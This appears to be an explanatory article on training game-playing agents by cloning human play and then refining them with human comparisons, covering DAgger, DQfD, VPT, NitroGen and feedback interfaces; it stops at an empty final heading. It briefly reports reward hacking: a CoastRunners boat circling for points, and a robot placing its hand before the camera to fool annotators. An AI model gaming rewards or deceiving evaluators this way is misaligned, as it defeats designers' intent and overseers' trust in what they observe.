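# Combining imitation learning with learning from human feedback in game-playing agents

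## Why game agents are taught with both demonstrations and human judgments

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses actions in a video game or board game. People can teach it without writing down a definition of good play. In imitation learning, the program is trained to copy recordings of people playing. In learning from human feedback, people watch the program play and judge what it does, and it learns to behave in ways they judge better. Researchers have combined the two methods since 2018, usually starting with imitation, and the same combination later became a common way to train language models.

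### The basic terms, in one game

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, the *agent* is the program that steers the boat. At each time step it receives an *observation*, such as the current picture on the screen, and takes an *action*, such as turning left. Its *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, it uses to choose the next action from what it observes. An *episode* is one run of the game, from the start to an end point such as the finish line.

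In most training the agent also receives a *reward* at each step, a number that measures how well things are going. In a video game the obvious choice is the points just scored. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that the total reward rises. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the usual aim is a policy that makes the expected value of

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

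as large as possible, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Whatever the designer wants from the agent has to enter through the rewards, because the sum contains nothing else.

### Scores that mislead and games without scores

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points by researchers who had assumed the score would reflect how well it raced. The boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average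 score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

This is a case of *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the measured reward while doing worse at what was intended. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward was wrong. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, say the problem arises because reinforcement learning treats the reward function as the complete definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation. They would rather treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, which may be flawed or incomplete. A designer could patch CoastRunners by rewarding distance along the course, but would first have to anticipate the lagoon problem or see it happen.

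Many tasks have no score. The competition that Shah and colleagues proposed takes place in Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game. One of its tasks is to make a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it, and nobody has a formula for how scenic a photograph is. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about an agent for many 3D games, still lists the absence of a clear reward as a central problem of open-world games.

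Even people who can write a reward function may spend a lot of time on it and get a disappointing result. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing one to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one that had learned from under an hour of human judgments. This is a single example from the method's inventors, but it fits the common experience that a backflip is easier to recognise than to describe in equations.

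### What demonstrations can and cannot do

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person playing, with observations and actions. The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action the human took in each recorded situation. Training this *cloned policy* requires no reward. The lagoon problem also mostly disappears, since nearly all human players of CoastRunners try to complete the course and a policy that copies them would too.

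Demonstrations are also rich in information. In the standard Atari set-up, an agent acts about 15 times a second and chooses among 18 actions, so an hour of recorded play contains more than 50,000 choices. Most repeat the previous choice, so they carry much less information than the count suggests, but together they show how to make progress in the game. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, measured how much demonstrations help in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for consoles. The agent had to cross a small island to one of three launch pads, which takes a good player about ten seconds. An agent acting at random never reached a pad, while a policy cloned from 9,875 hours of ordinary human play reached one in 56 percent of 1,000 episodes.

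However, the demonstrator has to be able to play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, note that this demands more of a person than judging outcomes does. Some tasks have no suitable demonstrator, such as controlling a simulated robot whose many joints are nothing like a human body. A policy trained to copy every game in a large archive also learns the habits of beginners and of players who set out to spoil the match.

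Learning only from demonstrations may also limit how well an agent can play. Ibarz and colleagues state that imitation cannot take an agent significantly beyond human performance. A recent survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), says that imitation is not in general meant to outperform the expert, but that some methods add mechanisms that let it.

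*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed with chess that plain copying can sometimes produce an agent that outplays the players it copies, too. The researchers trained networks to predict the next move in games between human players below a chosen rating. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500. This improvement depends on how the network picks its moves. A network that has learned perfectly from a mixture of players reproduces the average of their move probabilities. If it samples moves from that average, its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best player's. (The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position.) But if the network nearly always plays the most probable move, it is in effect taking a majority vote, and blunders that differ from player to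 player are outvoted.

In the same experiment, the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in the data. Voting removes scattered errors but not errors that most of the players share, and it also removes brilliant moves that few of them would play. The demonstrators' skill therefore limits an imitating agent less strictly than Ibarz and colleagues state, but the agent still needs some other signal of what is better to find better strategies than its demonstrators.

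### What judgments can and cannot do

Human judgments can supply that signal. Usually, a person called the *annotator* watches two *clips*, short segments of recorded play, and gives a *comparison* by saying which is better or that they are equal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method on Atari games and simulated robots, with clips of one to two seconds. The annotators were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Annotators need to recognise good play but don't need to be capable of it, so their own skill doesn't limit the agent's.

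However, a person cannot judge everything an agent does while it learns, because deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a *reward model*, a network that learns from the comparisons to assign numerical rewards to behaviour, and used it to score the rest. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with the game. The contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

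Judgments are quick to give because each one contains so little information. At 3 to 5 seconds an answer, a person working without a break gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, and less when the answer was predictable. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people provide a few hundred bits per hour in practice. Teaching a long game this way is slow, but it can be enough for one compact skill. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, while accumulating some 70 hours of experience.

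Worse, an annotator can only compare what the agent actually does, and an agent without demonstrations starts by acting at random. In Bleeding Edge, two clips of random play would show characters wandering near their starting point, and an annotator who cares about the launch pads would have no reason to prefer either clip. Adding more annotators would not help, because the agent has to do something good by chance before anyone can approve of it. In games that require a long chain of correct actions, that may never happen.

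Judgments also reflect the annotator's mistakes. In OpenAI's account of the 2017 work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved that problem by adding visual cues for depth. Mistakes that come from an annotator's poor understanding of the game are harder to fix.

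### Why combine them, and in what order

Cloning a policy changes the behaviour that the annotator sees. In Bleeding Edge, the cloned agent reached all three launch pads, with the same bias towards the middle one as human players. Someone who wants it to use only the left pad can express that preference with a single comparison between a run to the left and a run to the right. The agent has already learned from the recordings how to cross the island, so the annotator's few hundred bits of feedback an hour can be used to teach it which pad to choose.

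Unlike copying, human comparisons can separate the wanted behaviour from everything else in the recordings, and they give reinforcement learning a reward to keep increasing after the agent matches its demonstrators. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The combined method needs a person who can play the game, so it loses one of the main advantages of learning from judgments alone. The agent can also still exploit errors in the learned reward model, just as the boat exploited the targets.

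The combined procedure runs as follows.

1. Record people playing, and clone their play to get a first policy.
2. Let the cloned policy play, and ask annotators to compare clips of the result.
3. Train a reward model on the comparisons.
4. Improve the cloned policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model in place of a score.
5. Test the agent, using a score that was hidden from it or a fresh set of human judges.

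Ibarz and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 4 throughout training, so annotators kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour. Other versions collect most of the comparisons once, from the cloned policy.

### A short history

Researchers trained game agents to copy people and then improve by reinforcement learning before they added human judgments to the procedure. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion, began with a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this network predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games. The original network was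 the weaker player, but it worked better inside AlphaGo's search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

AlphaStar followed the same path in 2019 in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players command armies in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the cloned agent was already better than 84 percent of ranked human players. After reinforcement learning on wins and losses, the final agent ranked above 99.8 percent. According to the paper, human data mattered because a policy that has learned to fight with ground units loses more often when it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and random variation is very unlikely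 to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. Reinforcement learning therefore started from the cloned policy and penalized action probabilities that drifted away from human play.

Neither program needed a human judge, because the rules of Go and StarCraft determine who wins. Christiano and colleagues had shown in 2017 that comparisons between clips of play could replace the score, but their agents started from random play. Ibarz and colleagues combined imitation with comparisons in 2018. They trained agents to imitate an expert game tester in nine Atari games, then continued training with the score hidden and a reward learned from comparisons. This combination beat imitation alone in most of the games. In most of their experiments, the comparisons came from a *synthetic annotator*, a program that reads the hidden score and picks the clip that earned more.

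This sequence of steps is now best known from language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors write examples of good answers, trained GPT-3 to imitate them, collected rankings of the model's outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings and applied reinforcement learning. They trace the feedback method to the earlier work on simulated robots and Atari. Two years later, Jelley and colleagues applied the language-model procedure to a game, using synthetic comparisons. SIMA 2 also starts from human play, but when it then trains itself in a new game, a Gemini model sets the tasks and scores the attempts.

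## Cloning human play to get a first policy

Training a cloned policy is simple. Most of the difficulties appear when it plays the game, because the actions it predicts affect the states it encounters next.

### The loss on one frame

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a network with adjustable weights $\theta$ that gives a probability to every available action. Training changes the weights to make the following sum, the *loss*, as small as possible:

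$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the person took at step $t$, and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations up to that point. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) describes this as a classification problem with the possible actions as classes.

In one frame of Minecraft, a player might be facing a tree and pressing the attack button to chop it. If the policy gives "attack" a probability of 0.2, this frame adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the frame adds only 0.36. When people attack in 70 percent of such frames and walk on in the other 30 percent, the loss is lowest if the policy gives those actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

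The loss is a poor guide to how well the policy will play. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a Minecraft agent that uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard and acts 20 times a second. At that speed, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that chooses "attack" with probability 0.98 in each frame, independently, completes all 60 only about 30 percent of the time. The researchers found that the loss on one set of human recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but the agent's play did not get noticeably worse, so they had to run the agent in the game to find out how good it was.

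### Why small errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Games break this assumption because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrated the problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A simple policy learned to copy a person's steering from a small image of the screen. More laps of human driving did not make the policy fall off less often. The laps were much alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

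A classic bound describes how bad this can get. Suppose that, in situations the expert visits, the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert's policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$. An episode lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

At each of the $T$ steps, the policy has at most about an $\epsilon$ chance of making its first mistake. After that it may be in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying $T$, $\epsilon$ and $T$ gives a bound of $T^2\epsilon$ on the extra cost. With one error per 1,000 steps, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost in an episode of 100 steps and 40 units in an episode of 200. At 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of Atari play,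 it allows complete failure. The extra cost does grow this fast in some problems, though many games give a player the chance to recover.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A policy first learns to copy recordings of the expert's play. The policy then plays, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. A new policy trains on these answers and all the earlier recordings, and the cycle repeats. If the resulting policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins the game, and DAgger then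 loses its advantage over copying the expert's recordings alone.

In Super Tux Kart, after 15 training rounds of about one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain clone never learned what to do when it was pressed up against one and often stayed stuck there. DAgger's policies reached those positions during training and learned to get out of them.

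In DAgger, as in learning from comparisons, people respond to the agent's own behaviour. But they have to say what the agent should do rather than which result is better, so they still need to be good at the game. DAgger also needs an expert throughout training. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes a competition entry, calls such methods infeasible without access to an expert.

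More recent theory is kinder to plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) considers a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same situation, and assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from. With $n$ recorded episodes and the logarithmic loss above, the clone's shortfall in total reward is at most of the order of

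$$R \left( \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \epsilon_{\text{opt}} \right)$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the gap between the loss reached in training and the lowest possible loss. The episode length does not appear in the guarantee. If the learner instead minimises the number of wrong actions, the same gap can reduce the total reward by $R\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ times the episode length. The logarithmic loss does better because its sum over an episode depends on the probability of reproducing the entire episode, whereas the count of wrong actions treats each step separately.

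The result shows that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. It doesn't guarantee that a cloned game agent will play well over long episodes, because real players are not deterministic and a network is unlikely to represent a person's policy exactly.

### Cloning with action values

Some agents learn values instead of probabilities. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari agents this way. To make them imitate human play, they used a loss from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, a method known as DQfD:

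$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The expert's action is $a_E$. The term $\ell(a_E,a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive number, the *margin*, for every other action.

Suppose the expert's action has value 2.0, the only alternative has value 2.5, and the margin is 1. The expression in brackets is 2.0 for the expert's action and 3.5 for the alternative. The larger is 3.5, so the loss is $3.5 - 2.0 = 1.5$. Training raises the first value and lowers the second until the expert's action leads by at least 1, for example at 2.9 against 1.9. The loss is then zero and stops pushing. (Hester and colleagues used a margin of 0.8, which would make the loss in this example 1.3.)

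The margin loss is necessary because demonstrations leave most actions untried. Q-learning updates each value towards the reward received plus the best value available in the next situation. If that best value belongs to an action nobody took, it is arbitrary, and the updates spread it through the network. The margin loss keeps the values of untried actions below the value of the expert's action. DQfD combines it with ordinary Q-learning losses, so that the values also fit the rewards and reinforcement learning can continue from them. The demonstrations stay in the training data permanently, and the margin loss applies only to them.

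Hester and colleagues tested this on 42 Atari games, using each game's own score as the reward. Pure imitation with the logarithmic loss did worse than the demonstrator in every game. DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration in 14 games. In 41 games, it did better than a similar agent without demonstrations over the first million steps.

### Where enough play comes from

Hester and colleagues needed only 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps of human play per game, or roughly 6 to 84 minutes. Cloning alone takes far more in a large 3D game. Baker and colleagues trained Minecraft policies on amounts of play ranging from one hour to about 70,000 hours. The policies began to make crafting tables, an early step in the game, only with more than 5,000 hours. Paying people to record 70,000 hours of play would have cost millions of dollars.

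The internet has plenty of gameplay video, but the video doesn't record which buttons the player pressed. VPT inferred the actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. For instance, if the inventory screen opens in the following frame, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key. Baker and colleagues trained this network on 1,962 hours of contractor play with recorded inputs. On recordings it had not seen, it identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy. A smaller test suggested that 100 hours of contractor play might have been enough.

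The network then labelled 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video, filtered from 270,000, and a policy learned to imitate the labelled play. It chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and sometimes built a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on a small set of recordings of contractors building a house, the agent made crafting tables 213 times as often and started making stone tools.

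Baker and colleagues also used the clone as a starting point for reinforcement learning, with a hand-written reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random weights got almost no reward. The best agent, which had first received extra cloning on videos of the early game, made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12 percent for human players with the same goal. Training needed a KL penalty, a term that discourages the new policy's action probabilities from moving far from the clone's. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, probably because the agent forgot skills before it reached the stage where they were useful.

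VPT's labelling network worked only for Minecraft. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained one for many games, using 335 hours of recordings that 14 people made in a month across 31 games and applications. It could label games that were not in its training data, and the team used it to label more than 1,000 hours of YouTube video. Another approach starts without real button presses. As *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains, most work in robotics infers *latent* actions, which are internal codes that help to predict the next frame, and connects them to real controls later.

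Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, collected 71,000 hours of video that already shows the player's inputs. In these videos, a picture of a gamepad appears in a corner of the screen, and its buttons light up as the player presses them. Software locates the gamepad by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. When checked against real recordings, the network's readings were right about the buttons in 96 percent of frames and somewhat less precise about the joysticks. After filtering, 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games remained.

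The policy trained on this collection takes one frame as input and produces the next 16 actions. Without further training, it completed some of the tasks in a test set of ten commercial games. To test transfer to unseen games, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training data, then trained the policy further on a limited amount of play from that game. They did this for two games, each time comparing the policy with an identical network trained only on play from the new game. The broadly trained policy completed 10 percent more tasks on average in a game viewed from above at an angle, and 25 percent more in a 3D action role-playing game. These gains are relative, so an increase from 40 to 44 percent would count as 10 percent.

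The largest gain, 52 percent, was for combat in the 3D game when only 30 hours of play from that game were available. Navigation improved by 25 percent, but tasks specific to that game improved by 5 percent. The policy seems to have learned skills that many action games share. It still needed recordings of the new game, and it cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead.

### Preparing the recordings

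Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) point out in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* that earlier successes involved engineering for particular games, and they tested a general approach on twelve games. Even a general approach requires several decisions about the data.

**Mouse and joystick movements** are continuous, but the loss above needs a list of possible actions. Predicting a single number by least squares averages the players' choices, so if half dodge left and half dodge right, the prediction is to stand still. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) reports better results from dividing mouse movement into 19 horizontal and 13 vertical options. The options are close together near zero, where aiming needs precision, and far apart for large turns. A finer grid gives more control but needs more data. NitroGen keeps joystick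 positions continuous. Its network takes 16 small steps to turn random noise into a sequence of actions, so it can produce either dodge rather than their average.

**Idle frames.** Players often press nothing. A policy that always takes its most probable action may then stand still, see the same picture again and never move. Magne and colleagues found that their policy did nothing too often when they trained on all the video, so they kept only segments in which the player was acting in at least half of the time steps, which removed 45 percent of the data. Some idle frames are worth keeping, since waiting is sometimes the right move. Choi and colleagues' labelling network instead predicts each input event together with its time, so it doesn't have to output "nothing happened" at every time step.

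**Memory.** A policy that sees only the current frame cannot remember what was in a room it has left, so VPT's policy also receives past frames. But people usually keep doing what they were just doing, so a network that sees more history can predict well by repeating the last action without learning why the player chose it. This is a form of *causal confusion*, a known weakness of cloning. NitroGen covers up the on-screen gamepad in its training video to block one such shortcut. It reports no benefit from more than one past frame, probably because the current frame is usually enough in action games. That finding is unlikely to hold for games that depend on hidden information.

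NitroGen deliberately uses data from both expert and casual players. This exposes the policy to a wider range of situations, including some that experts never get into, but it also teaches weaker play. Players also use different button layouts and sensitivity settings, so the same input can have different effects. One compromise, used in VPT, is to clone a broad collection of play first and then a smaller one chosen for the desired behaviour.

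An action that occurs in one frame in a hundred has little influence on the loss, even if it wins the game. The designer can multiply the loss on those frames by, say, ten, but this distorts the policy. In a situation where people take the action 1 percent of the time, the weighted loss is lowest when the policy takes it about 9 percent of the time. Giving more weight to whole situations, whatever the player did in them, avoids this distortion because the proportions of actions within each situation stay the same. Direct tests of either kind of reweighting in cloned game agents are hard to find, but there is good evidence of what happens to rare behaviour without reweighting.

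### Which human habits a clone picks up

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Experienced players follow conventions that let them read more into a hint than it literally states. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured these conventions by subtracting how often each play failed from how often it would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning. A large positive difference suggests that the partners share an unstated rule. For people, the difference averaged 26 percentage points.

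A policy cloned from 1,700 human games reproduced the most common convention, in which a colour hint about a player's newest card usually means "play this now". In that situation, the clone beat the literal prediction by 60 points, compared with 57 for an AI agent that had developed the same convention without human data.

The clone did not reproduce rarer human habits. Skilled players sometimes give a colour hint about one card to tell their partner to play a different one. In plays that followed such hints, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points, while the clone was 6 points below it (uncertainty range −22 to +13). When people played their newest card without any hint about it, they beat the prediction by 49 points. The clone had learned that people sometimes play such cards, but not when; it fell 32 points short of the prediction, and 95.5 percent of those plays failed.

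The clone lost conventions for situations that were rare in the recordings, regardless of how much those conventions helped. Each kind of unhinted play made up only about 1 percent of the plays in the human data. Cloning did not fail in general, since a clone of the AI agent trained on the same amount of data kept most of that agent's conventions. The correlation between that clone and its source rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000, so human habits that vanish at 1,700 games might survive in a much larger collection.

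The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal paired it with the AI agent. That agent rarely uses indirect hints, so the clone may have responded to some hints as if they were indirect when they were not. The comparison is fairer for unhinted cards, where the clone of the AI agent, playing with the same partner, did about as well as the literal prediction.

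### Cloning with later training in mind

A clone that ignores rare actions is also a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce actions the agent tries. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that ordinary cloning from too few demonstrations can leave out actions the demonstrator needs, and that later training on the clone's own behaviour may never find them.

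Wagenmaker and colleagues' alternative makes the policy less certain in situations with few recordings. Suppose a person reached a situation four times and, of four available actions, chose left three times and right once. Ordinary cloning gives the actions probabilities of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The alternative adds one to each count before dividing, which gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. After 400 visits in the same proportions, each untried action would get only about 0.0025. The final policy mixes a small share of these probabilities into the ordinary clone. In theory, this keeps the clone's performance guarantee, whereas adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would make the policy worse in situations where it already chose the right action.

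Real tasks rarely repeat a situation exactly, so the practical version trains several networks on resampled versions of the recordings. Where the networks' predictions disagree, it adds noise to the recorded actions before training the policy on them. When the task was lifting an object with a simulated robot, the policy succeeded 74 percent of the time after 1,000 practice attempts, compared with 59 percent when training started from an ordinary clone. The gain was smaller in two other tasks, and in one of them a simpler way of adding noise did slightly better.

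Cloning can be changed to help later reinforcement learning, but Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this only in robot control, with two simulators and one real robot arm, and their reward was success at the task rather than human judgment. Still, a similar problem appeared when VPT was trained to play Minecraft. When reinforcement learning started from the general clone, the agent learned to build furnaces but never to smelt iron in them, probably because the clone was so unlikely to try it. The agent that had first received extra cloning on early-game videos learned to smelt iron and went on to find diamonds.

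## Designing the interface through which people give feedback

Once a cloned policy can play, people have to judge what it does. The interface determines how much play they see, which answers they can give and how many they can give per hour.

| Design | What the person sees | Possible answers | Time needed | What an answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short clips | A second or two of play in each | Left, right, equal, cannot compare | About 3 to 7 seconds | Which short stretch of play is better |
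| Two whole episodes | Two complete runs | Left, right, equal | Up to the length of both runs | Which run is better, but not which moments made it so |
| Marks along a recording | One episode, with controls for moving through it | Good or bad marks at any moment | Depends on how closely the person looks | When the agent made progress or a mistake |
| Live praise or criticism | The agent while it learns | Good or bad | As long as the agent is learning | Whether the latest action was good |
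| Taking over the controls | The game from the agent's viewpoint | The right actions themselves | The full length of the episode | Where the agent fails and what it should do instead |
| Comparison with a reason | Two short clips | A choice, plus a reason from a list | About 8 seconds | Which clip is better and what decided it |

### Two short clips

In Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 Atari experiments, the annotator watched two clips of 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds each, and answered left, right, equal or "cannot compare". The researchers discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

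The longest version of the experiment used 6,800 answers per game. At 750 answers an hour, near the slow end of the range in the 2017 experiments, one person needs about nine hours. Each answer covers two clips of 25 steps, so the annotator sees at most 340,000 steps. The agent takes 50 million steps during training, or more than 900 hours of play, so people judge at most 0.7 percent of what it does.

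People's answers are cheap to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari experiment.

Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clip in that range. In the simulated robot tasks, single frames were much worse than clips.

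Even clips of a well-chosen length can leave out information that people need to compare them. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles, an agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge.

### Whole episodes

An annotator who watches a whole episode can see how it ends. This takes little time if episodes are short, as in Bleeding Edge, but much more in longer games. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips instead, and collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked about whole episodes, in less than ten times the human time. A comparison of whole episodes also doesn't identify which of many moments made one episode better, so the reward model has to infer this.

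Long episodes may have too little in common to compare. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team encountered this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions and another, the solver, responds. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) likens comparing two open-ended episodes to comparing apples and oranges. Each episode has its own room layout, conversation and tasks. If the agent fetches a cup in one episode and miscounts the chairs in another, a rater can't usefully say which episode is better.

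The team considered starting two episodes from the same situation and asking the setter to have the same interaction twice. But people respond to what the agent does, so long interactions diverge even when they start identically. In robotics, it is also hard to put everything back where it was. Language models don't have this problem because they can answer the same prompt twice.

A person can instead rate one episode at a time, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people who rated the behaviour of simulated robots often gave different ratings to runs with similar true scores, which a simulated rater would not do. Even so, agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse, so a learning method can tolerate some of this inconsistency.

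### Good and bad marks along a recording

For the Playhouse, the team asked annotators to judge different moments within the same episode. Annotators watched a recording from the solver's point of view, with the dialogue alongside it, and moved the mouse to scrub backwards and forwards. They placed a positive mark wherever the solver made progress and a negative mark wherever it went wrong.

Written rules defined both kinds of event. The solver earned a positive mark for completing an instruction or getting closer to completing it, and a negative mark for making a clear mistake or doing something irrelevant. In one example from the rules, the instruction was to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. The solver deserved a positive mark for each of three steps, which were picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It deserved a negative mark for picking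 up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over.

The annotators also marked everything the solver said. They marked wrong answers as negative and relevant questions as progress. For example, if the setter asked for "the ball" and there were two, they marked it as a positive event when the solver asked which one.

Annotators placed about 14 marks in each five-minute episode, or one every 21 seconds. The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings. Most episodes had only one annotator. The recordings included people playing with each other as well as with the agent, so the marks covered long stretches of good behaviour as well as the agent's mistakes. The team then trained a reward model by treating each mark as a preference between an earlier and a later moment.

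Marks show when something happened, which a comparison of whole episodes cannot. But every mark counts equally, whether the solver has finished the task or only picked up the right object. The team also warns that people may find it easier to judge immediate progress than long-term consequences. If annotators usually mark an action as a step backwards, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

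### Praise and criticism during play

Annotators can also give feedback while the agent is learning. Knox and Stone introduced an early method for this, TAMER, in 2009. A TAMER agent learns to predict how much the annotator will approve of each action and chooses the one with the highest predicted approval. Deep TAMER, from 2017, uses a deep neural network to extend the method to more complex observations, such as screen images.

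COACH, also from 2017, instead takes praise to mean that an action was better than what the agent currently tends to do. Suppose a trainer praises an agent for walking to a door, then stops praising it once the agent does so every time. If the agent treats praise as a reward, walking to the door has lost its value. In COACH, silence means that the action is no better than usual, so the agent has no reason to change.

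The Interactive Agents Team sees interpretation as the main difficulty with live feedback, because researchers have treated the feedback as a reward, an estimate of long-term value, or a judgment relative to current behaviour. If trainers give numbers, the scale is also arbitrary.

In complex games, a more basic obstacle is the time the trainer must spend. As Christiano and colleagues point out, an agent trained with COACH learns only in episodes where the trainer is giving feedback. For the Atari experiments described above, that would mean watching more than 900 hours of play for each game. TAMER learns a model of the trainer's feedback, but it was used on much simpler tasks that its agents could learn relatively quickly.

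### Taking over the controls

The Playhouse researchers also tried a variant with two people and one agent. The first person gave instructions as usual. The second, called the co-pilot, watched from the agent's viewpoint and took control of its character when the agent clearly failed. The co-pilot then finished the task and handed control back.

During a takeover, the software blocked the agent's actions and fed it the co-pilot's actions as if the agent had chosen them. This kept the agent's memory consistent with what had happened, so it could continue afterwards. The recordings showed who was in control at each moment, which let the researchers find situations where the agent was failing and use them as test cases.

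As in DAgger, the corrections begin in situations the agent has reached by itself, but the co-pilot only has to notice a failure and play on from there, rather than label every frame. The recording then contains the mistake followed by a demonstration of how to repair it, and annotators can mark both. However, each episode occupies two people for its full length, and the co-pilot has to be able to do the task.

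### Comparisons with a reason

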